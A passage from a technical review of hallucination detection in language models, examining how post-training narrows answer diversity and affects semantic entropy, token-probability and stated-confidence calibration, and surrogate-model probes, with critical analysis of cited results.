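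Liu mainly blames DPO, but these figures are weak evidence for that. In the Mistral line, fine-tuning and DPO each removed about 0.6 groups, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight. In Tulu-3, 0.5% is a single question, and the average number of groups went up in the last step. Qwen3's developers haven't released a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the largest drop can't be traced to a stage. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for blaming DPO in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that DPO damaged the calibration of sampled answers in a similar Mistral line much more than fine-tuning did.

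### How much depends on the grouping

The 28.5% for Qwen3-14B also depends on what counts as the same answer. On the same questions, grouping answers that imply each other, the method closest to standard semantic entropy, gave 6% to 9%. Grouping answers by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) gave 18% to 95.5%, depending on the similarity cutoff.

Liu argues that embeddings reveal when differently worded answers mean the same thing. Two embedding models grouped Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to the same 50 questions. They found a single group for 78% and 92% of the questions, but their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This suggests that the cutoff was too loose and both models merged nearly everything, although Liu counts the result as an independent replication. In a check on questions with a single embedding group, only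 19% of the answer pairs implied each other. That test may be too strict for long answers, which can agree on the main point and differ in detail, but the result hardly supports the higher figures.

The base models' answers were grouped only by shared characters, so the comparison between base and post-trained models partly measures wording. An assistant that has learned to open every reply the same way will produce answers that share many characters, even if they later differ. A base model may phrase one fact in ten ways and get ten groups. The number of groups also depends on answer length. When Liu raised the token limit from 40 to 200 on 50 questions, the share of questions with only one group fell from 32% to 8% for post-trained Qwen3-14B, and the average number of groups rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

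A base model with more than nine groups per ten answers also isn't obviously easier to monitor. The base version of Qwen3-14B had an average semantic entropy of 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, which leaves little room for wrong answers to score higher than right ones. Liu gives no AUROC for the base models, so the experiment shows that post-training made answers more alike, but not that it made errors harder to detect.

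### Does the narrowing explain poor detection?

Semantic entropy computed from the character groups had an AUROC of 0.548 for post-trained Qwen3-14B on all 790 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 0.599 for token entropy. On the 40% of questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603. Semantic entropy is zero for every one of those questions, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

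Unanimous answers explain little of this poor result. On the questions where the samples varied, semantic entropy still scored only 0.572. Grouping by implication left at most 9% of questions unanimous and did even worse, at about 0.51. Uniform answers therefore can't be the main reason that method failed, although Liu says the scores show that they are the bottleneck. The choice of questions is a more likely cause, since TruthfulQA targets misconceptions. The labels may also have contributed, because they came from a 3-billion-parameter model that agreed with labels based on the reference answers only 77% of the time.

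Semantic entropy does much better on trivia. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 on TriviaQA for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.75 to 0.88 on the same dataset for three models of 3 to 4 billion. Models of this size also make some errors unanimously. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations, so semantic entropy misses some errors but is still useful.

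Liu argues that token entropy has a small advantage because preference training suppresses differences between answers but leaves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. This explanation doesn't fit the measurements on the Mistral line, where average token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the DPO model, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%. Token entropy did better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.724 for Qwen3-14B, but counting the tokens in the reply scored 0.849.

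### Reasoning models and the stages of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through a more complete set of models. The researchers used Olmo 3, an open family with published versions from every stage of training, to follow three lines from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. For the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without any fine-tuning or DPO first.

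For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between their sentence embeddings. They removed the written reasoning first, so the figures describe only the final answers. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
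| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In this family, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity, which counts against treating DPO as the general cause. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in the Think line to its training data, 2.3 million worked examples from only two teacher models. The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model and then trains on more varied sources, which restored some of the lost diversity and left more for DPO to remove.

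RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the variety of sampled answers, because it changed the model less than Think's training did, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On school mathematics, the RL-Zero versions got 49% to 61% of answers right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Switching off the written reasoning didn't restore variety to the Think models' answers, although it lowered their accuracy by up to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers. A team that wants to use semantic entropy on a reasoning model therefore can't undo the narrowing by asking for direct answers.

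Some of the narrowing should help a detector. If a base model answers a question correctly in nine of 16 samples and the trained model does so in all 16, entropy falls because there are fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing was of this kind by comparing only the correct answers. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the narrowing remained, so most of it came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. They also found that post-trained models still made logically distinct claims, even when the embeddings of their answers had moved close together. Semantic entropy depends on such logical differences, so post-training may harm it less than the table suggests, but the team didn't test any detectors.

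The best time to measure a reasoning model's uncertainty may depend on how it was post-trained. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own attempts, confidence is useful early on but can later become misleading, with worse answers getting higher confidence. Averaging token probabilities over the whole text could therefore hide a usable signal.

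### Probability on the wrong first token

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined probabilities directly, without sampling. They compared nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, with their base versions on short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. For each question, they took the first token of every accepted form of the right answer and added up the probabilities that the model gave to those tokens at the start of its answer. For St Basil's Cathedral, these tokens include "Saint", "St" and "C".

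If the sum was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, Yeom and colleagues called the error a commitment failure. In the instruction-tuned models, the share of such errors rose from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger models more often give a wrong answer despite having learned the right one.

The measure can't support that conclusion, because different answers often share a first token. If the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if the model would never have continued with "Smith". In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fits the right answer but the continuation doesn't. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, around 80% of these cases matched an accepted form of the answer for at least two tokens.

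Some of these errors may have been correct answers. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it contained none of the accepted forms, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a hallucination. One of their examples of an error is "George Washington Carver" for George Washington, which should have passed under this rule because it contains the accepted answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 33% of the questions right, whereas the similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 69% on TriviaQA and 31% on NQ-Open in Li and colleagues' experiments. Strict marking could explain part of that difference.

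A stricter subset, which leaves out errors whose first token fits the right answer, makes up 3% to 10% of the instruction-tuned models' errors. Even this may be too high, since probability on the token "Saint" could belong to some other saint. The table gives both measures for the pairs in which the base model answered a reasonable share of the questions. The strict shares for base models are calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

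| Model | All commitment failures, base | All, instruct | Strict subset, base | Strict subset, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 16% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 28% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 33% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 47% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 41% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Both shares rise with size in the base Llama models too, and at around 70 billion parameters instruction tuning makes little consistent difference. Post-training therefore isn't the main reason commitment failures become more common as models grow.

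Post-training seems to affect how strongly a model favours the wrong token. Within the strict subset, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed at roughly 0.3 in the base models of both families. The small Qwen base models are poor comparisons because they usually began their answers with a line break and got no more than 3% of the questions right. But the difference between base and instruction-tuned models also appears in Llama, and in Qwen2.5-72B the probability is 0.31 before instruction tuning and 0.57 after.

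Sampling can detect these errors. At the ordinary sampling temperature of 1, a token with a probability of 0.57 would come first in all ten samples only 0.4% of the time. The definition also requires a probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer's first tokens, which excludes errors where the wrong token has a probability above 0.8. The rise to 0.57 therefore shows that instruction tuning sharpens a model's token probabilities, but provides little evidence about self-consistent errors.

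Yeom and colleagues also propose that a right answer often loses because its probability is split between several forms, such as "Saint" and "St". In Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, however, the right answer usually lost because it had less probability overall. Its likeliest form had an average probability of 0.26 in the strict failures and 0.78 in correct answers, and the totals over all forms were nearly the same (0.26 and 0.79). Adding the probabilities of all forms before choosing an answer corrected 6% to 7% of the strict failures in the two largest base models and about 2% in their instruction-tuned versions.

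The study's most direct evidence on detection is in an appendix, which compares how well the probability of the generated tokens separates right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs in the table above, AUROC was lower after instruction tuning. It fell by 0.02 or less in the two smallest Llama models, 0.072 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.026 in Llama-3.1-70B and 0.071 in Qwen2.5-72B. Scale can't explain the drop, since both models in each pair are the same size. The drop is moderate, and it was measured for token probability, not for the spread of samples.

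### Easier to read from the inside

In the same study, Yeom and colleagues used the probability a model gave the correct option to separate right from wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They report AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.999 for instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.558 to 0.748 for base models. This score can't be used as a detector, because computing it requires knowing the correct option. The near-perfect AUROCs also follow almost automatically from sharp preferences. If a model always gives more than half its probability to the option it chooses, the correct option has more than half when the model is right and less than half when it is wrong, so AUROC is 1.

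The probes are more informative. Yeom and colleagues trained a new one for each model to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. For the four Qwen3.5 sizes, the AUROCs were:

| Parameters | Middle layer, base | Middle layer, instruct | Last layer, base | Last layer, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.503 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.637 |
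| 2 billion | 0.553 | 0.718 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| 4 billion | 0.742 | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.798 |
| 9 billion | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.835 |

In the middle layer, the instruction-tuned models are ahead by about 0.12 on average. In the last layer, their average lead is only 0.025, and the 9-billion-parameter base model is slightly ahead. The main text gives a last-layer lead of 0.08, which doesn't match these scores. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a base model that is about to write a line break may not have settled on an answer yet. After one more token, the base models' last-layer scores rose by 0.03 on average, while the other scores barely changed.

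So the same training can make the output probabilities a worse guide and the hidden states a slightly better one. This is possible because hidden states can hold information that the output doesn't show. In Lee and colleagues' tests on prepared text, instruction tuning left probe scores almost unchanged, which also suggests that the internal signal survives. But the models in the probe table have at most 9 billion parameters, and the questions are multiple-choice. Nobody has yet run probes and semantic entropy side by side on the base and post-trained versions of one large model.

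### Training that keeps the variety

If training narrows the range of answers, different training might preserve it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the narrowing to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. One part of this penalty rewards varied output, and the other rewards answers that were already likely under the starting model. A single setting, $\beta$, normally controls both, so developers can't increase the reward for variety without also pulling the model back towards its starting point. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own setting, and report more varied answers and better-calibrated token probabilities.

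Li and colleagues trained a model to make its hallucinations easier to detect. In their fine-tuning step, the model learned several differently worded correct answers to each question. In their DPO step, it learned to prefer a list of rewordings to a list of near-copies. Neither step taught it to give different facts, but semantic entropy rose more on questions it got wrong than on those it got right, perhaps because facts the model has learned only weakly also vary when the wording varies more.

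With both diversity steps, semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question already reached 0.803, so the full increase overstates the benefit of variety. Accuracy also fell from 58.8% for the original model to 52.8% with the diversity steps and 48.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The extra mistakes may have been easy to detect, which could also have raised AUROC.

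The DPO step alone gives a fairer test, because it left accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged or slightly higher in all three models. AUROC rose by 0.075 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.038 for Llama-3-8B and 0.016 for Mistral-7B. On SQuAD, it rose for Qwen and Llama but fell slightly for Mistral. Li and colleagues also report that entropy from a retrained model can flag errors in the original model's answers, so a developer might answer with the original and use the retrained copy only to detect errors.

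*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) builds the signal into reinforcement learning instead. It rewards each sampled answer based on whether the answer is correct and how much the other samples agree with it. The aim is a model whose samples agree when it is right and differ when it is wrong. This training needs questions with checkable answers, so it would be useful for detecting hallucinations only if its effects carried over to questions without them.

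## Whether calibration survives scale and post-training

Post-training can change how confident a model is without changing which questions are hard for it. A detector that only ranks answers may then still work, but a rule such as "flag every answer below 70% confidence" may fail because it relies on calibration. "Confidence" can mean the model's token probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers, or a figure it writes out, and training does not affect all three in the same way.

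### Calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

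Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 100 with 80%, and gets 75 of the first group and 55 of the second right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.25, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.225$. The model is badly overconfident, but its confidence is still useful because the answers in the first group are right more often. Used to detect wrong answers, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.61. Replacing 95% with 75% and 80% with 55% reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.61, because the answers stay in the same order.

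A model's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for detecting hallucinations. If the model had assigned 65% confidence to all 200 answers, 130 of which were correct, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that confidence can distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers bin predictions differently. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, while others use bins of equal width.

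### Repairing calibration by rescaling

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a function preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so every cutoff on the new scale flags the same answers as some cutoff on the old one.

Temperature scaling is the simplest such function. It converts a confidence $c$ to log-odds, divides by a number $T$, and converts the result back:

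$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. No single temperature corrects both confidence levels in the example above, because moving 95% to 75% takes a $T$ of about 2.7 and moving 80% to 55% takes about 6.9. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, can correct both.

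Temperature scaling also can't move confidence across the 50% mark. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, no temperature will calibrate it. Shen often saw this problem in eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In 8 of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the ECE was 0.283 with temperature scaling and 0.060 with Platt scaling.

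The proof only covers rescaling the final confidence figure. Applying a temperature to a model's probabilities over several options can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model splits its probability 50–50 between two options on one question and 55–15–15–15 between four on another, so it is more confident on the second. At a temperature of 2, its top option stays at 50% on the first question but drops to 39% on the second. The order flips, and AUROC can change.

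Fitting a correction requires labelled answers from the model in use. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the search for the best temperature for Qwen2.5-0.5B reached the limit of its range, while Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction ($T = 0.97$). A temperature fitted on the small model would have badly miscalibrated the large one. A correction may not carry over between tasks either, since the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA was 8.94.

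### Token probabilities

Much of the optimism about calibration in large models goes back to Kadavath and colleagues. They gave base models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and used the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Using letters avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and the largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA.

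The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. P(True) was also poorly calibrated at first, with values mostly close to 50%. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved its calibration more than its AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined assistants trained from these models with RLHF. The assistants seemed badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix, and developers have since used much more of it.

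*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints a similar comparison for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023. Before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but afterwards they matched much less well. The result is still important because GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it. But it covers only multiple-choice questions, and a calibration plot doesn't show whether post-training also made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

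*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a US medical licensing question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, which fits the trend Kadavath and colleagues found, but the two models probably differed in training as well as size.

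Later work found the same loss of calibration after preference training in many other models, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls it universal. Supervised fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), it reduced the ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, made the model's confidence less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning also raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling the confidence scores could not have raised AUROC, so the training must have changed which answers the model was confident about. The paper proposes another round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, on the model's own outputs, to restore reliable confidence.

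Post-training seems to harm detection less than calibration. Yeom and colleagues found that the AUROC of token probability fell only moderately after instruction tuning. After post-training, token probability is slightly worse for ranking answers, but it may be far from the actual chance that an answer is right.

### Agreement among samples

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its free-text answers by sampling 50 answers per question, reducing each to its core answer, and taking the share that matched the most common one. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where 70% of its samples agree, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. The team ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

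Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, and even models below 1 billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues found a different trend for multiple-choice letters, so a calibration trend measured on one form of confidence may not hold for another.

It's surprising that base models are calibrated in this sense, because their training only rewards predicting the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability $c$, added up over every wording, and suppose that answer is right in a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the odds of that answer by $e^t$. The average loss changes at the rate

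$$\left.\frac{dL}{dt}\right|_{t=0} = c - a,$$

so unless $c = a$, a small adjustment would make the model better at predicting text. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, making it slightly less confident lowers the loss. Training is supposed to find improvements this easy.

Training can find the adjustment only if the model has some internal estimate of what it is going to answer, because making "Paris" answers less likely requires changing its probabilities from the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using school math problems. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the model tended to be well calibrated.

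They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. The argument assumes, plausibly, that pre-training finds every easy improvement. It also requires questions that resemble the training data, so they don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

If a model were perfectly calibrated, any answer it gave every time would be right. When a sizeable share of these unanimous answers are wrong, as Ma and colleagues' figures imply for Qwen3-8B, the self-consistent errors are therefore mostly a calibration failure at the highest level of confidence.

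Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to stay calibrated. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the first answer with probability $c$ gets an average reward of $0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$. This is highest when the model always gives the first answer, so its samples agree 100% of the time but are only 60% accurate. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect, but the reward always favours certainty. Many of the post-trained models in the experiments were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

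The explanation fails for a different reason when a model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. On a hard mathematics problem, the model can't predict its final answer before working it out, so training has no easy way to adjust the probabilities. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics, but they were overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. A correction fitted on the school problems would therefore have made their calibration worse on the harder ones.

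When overconfident models become better calibrated with size, part of the improvement follows automatically from their higher accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has 100% confidence, so its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. This is the highest error an overconfident model can have, and it falls as accuracy rises. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in these models beyond this limit.

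*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with versions that lack this training. Confidence is the agreement among ten answers to TriviaQA questions:

| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | ECE without it | ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
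| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The paper concludes that combining the two stages helps calibration and that either one alone corrupts it. Four models are too few to support this, particularly since the only one with both stages is also the largest. The results for the two fine-tuned models need not contradict the finding that supervised fine-tuning is harmless or even helpful, because these models reason before answering and the theory doesn't predict that such models will be calibrated.

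Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a set of ten samples makes up 62% of them on average, compared with 56% in a set of fifty. If the paper scored the most common answer, this would make every model look somewhat overconfident, especially those whose answers vary most. Post-training usually reduces variation, so the comparison could understate how much post-training harms calibration.

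### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model for a number works through any text interface, which makes stated confidence attractive for closed models. Shen asked each of the eleven models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The results for the Qwen2.5 family look at first like a clear case of calibration improving with size:

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
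|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 43% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 79% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

But the models' stated confidence hardly changed, with a median between 80% and 100% for all eleven models on both tasks. Calibration error fell because accuracy rose towards that level. A model of any size that habitually gives 90% confidence will look well calibrated on questions it gets 90% right, but will have an ECE of about 0.4 on questions it gets half right. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a large model's stated confidence is lower when its answers are wrong.

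AUROC improved with size in this family, but only to about 0.65. The rise fits Tao and colleagues' finding, from a much larger set of models, that stated confidence generally separates right from wrong answers better as models grow. Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than guessing. Shen's models gave one letter and one number without reasoning, and ran in compressed versions on a laptop, so larger models in normal use may well do better.

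Rescaling didn't make these figures much more useful. Platt scaling brought the ECE to 0.116 or lower in all 22 combinations of model and task. Shen then used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a cutoff above which, with 95% confidence, at most a fifth of the answers would be wrong, and found one in only three combinations. The small number of labelled questions made the test strict, but weak ranking was also a problem. If right and wrong answers get nearly the same scores, no cutoff will separate them, even when the scores are well calibrated.

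Post-training can inflate stated confidence. In RLHF, the network that scores replies tends to give higher scores to confident ones regardless of quality, so models learn to express high confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for high benchmark scores rewards guessing.

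However, in early tests on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the assistants' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, because post-training had damaged the calibration of the token probabilities. So a developer can't infer how well calibrated one form of confidence is from another, even within a single model.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

If ordinary rewards encourage overconfidence, a developer can change the reward. *Position* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can worsen the calibration of stated confidence and recommends training with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is the standard example. If a model states a confidence $q$ and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(q-y)^2$. With a true chance $p$ of being right,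 the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.40 on average if it states 100%, and 0.24 if it states 60%.

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) subtracts this penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. A model that states its true chance of success, $p$, then receives an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model is still rewarded for answering better as well as for stating its chances accurately.

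The starting point for such training also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds an initial fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT and reports improvements with three ways of measuring confidence. When confidence was combined over several attempts, ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on the kinds of question used in training and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other kinds. Even after the improvement, ECE was nearly twice as high on the unfamiliar kinds.

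The three confidence estimators are closely related, although the paper describes these gains as transferring across them. "Token probability" uses the probabilities of the tokens that state the model's confidence, and "self-consistency" averages the stated confidence over the attempts that reached the most common answer. The results don't show that CalibSFT calibrates the probability of the answer itself or the share of attempts that agree.

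Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem with new tasks in 2022. They trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model, when trained only on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage, where it gave low confidence to almost everything. Adding that task and others to the training raised its AUROC on last-word guessing to 0.853. Larger models generally generalized better to new tasks, although their calibration on those tasks was often poor.

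Training a model to assess itself can also change the abilities it is supposed to assess. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the decisions alone cut its mathematics performance to about a tenth of the original level. Reinforcement learning kept performance roughly at the original level. Because the training labels reflected the model's abilities before training, the researchers retested each trained model and judged its decisions against the new results.

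They scored the decisions with macro F1, which averages the F1 score for "attempt" and the F1 score for "hand over":

| Model | Mathematics, untrained | Mathematics, trained | Science, untrained | Science, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

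Scores after reinforcement learning fall as the models grow, but much of the decline could be because larger models fail less often, since macro F1 depends on how common failures are. For example, a model might hand over 80% of the questions it can't solve and 10% of those it can. Its macro F1 would be 0.85 if it fails on half the questions and 0.76 if it fails on a tenth of them. The training helped at every size, but we can't tell from these scores whether it helps large models less.

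For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the trained decision scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The lead is small, but the trained decision doesn't require the model to write solutions first, which would save computation on hard problems.

### What carries over to a larger model

Semantic calibration in base models is the most stable result across sizes, holding from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It's also the least useful for monitoring a frontier model, because the public uses post-trained models, often with written reasoning, and post-training and written reasoning each remove the reason to expect calibration. A team that finds good agreement-based calibration in a small base model has reason to expect it in a larger base model, but not in the assistant built from that larger model.

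Preference training made multiple-choice token probabilities less reliable in small open models, in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters and in GPT-4, so the direction of the effect seems to be the same across scales. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, so a temperature or cutoff from a small model is only a guess until someone checks it on the large one.

Trends in stated confidence are the easiest to misread, because a model can appear better calibrated just by answering more questions correctly. To test whether a larger model's stated confidence is better, a team would need to use questions that the model often gets wrong and report AUROC alongside calibration error. Training with a calibration reward may well work for larger models, since the incentive is the same at any size, but the resulting confidence still needs to be tested on kinds of questions that weren't in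 the training.

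## Whether a small model can judge a larger model's answers

Outsiders can't read a closed model's hidden states, but they can run its answers through an open model and read that model's hidden states. If a small open model works as a surrogate, a team could build a detector on cheap hardware and use it on text from any closed model.

### The cross-model probe

The method in *Too Consistent to Detect* works as follows:

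1. The model under test answers a question. A probe reads its hidden state at the last token of the answer and gives an error score, $s_M$.
2. A second model reads the same question and answer without writing anything. A separate probe reads its hidden state and gives another score, $s_V$.
3. The final score is a weighted sum of the two:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

Both probes learn from labelled answers written by the model under test. Tan and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on held-out questions. They then tested four surrogates on the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

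| Surrogate | Best $\lambda$ | Surrogate's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

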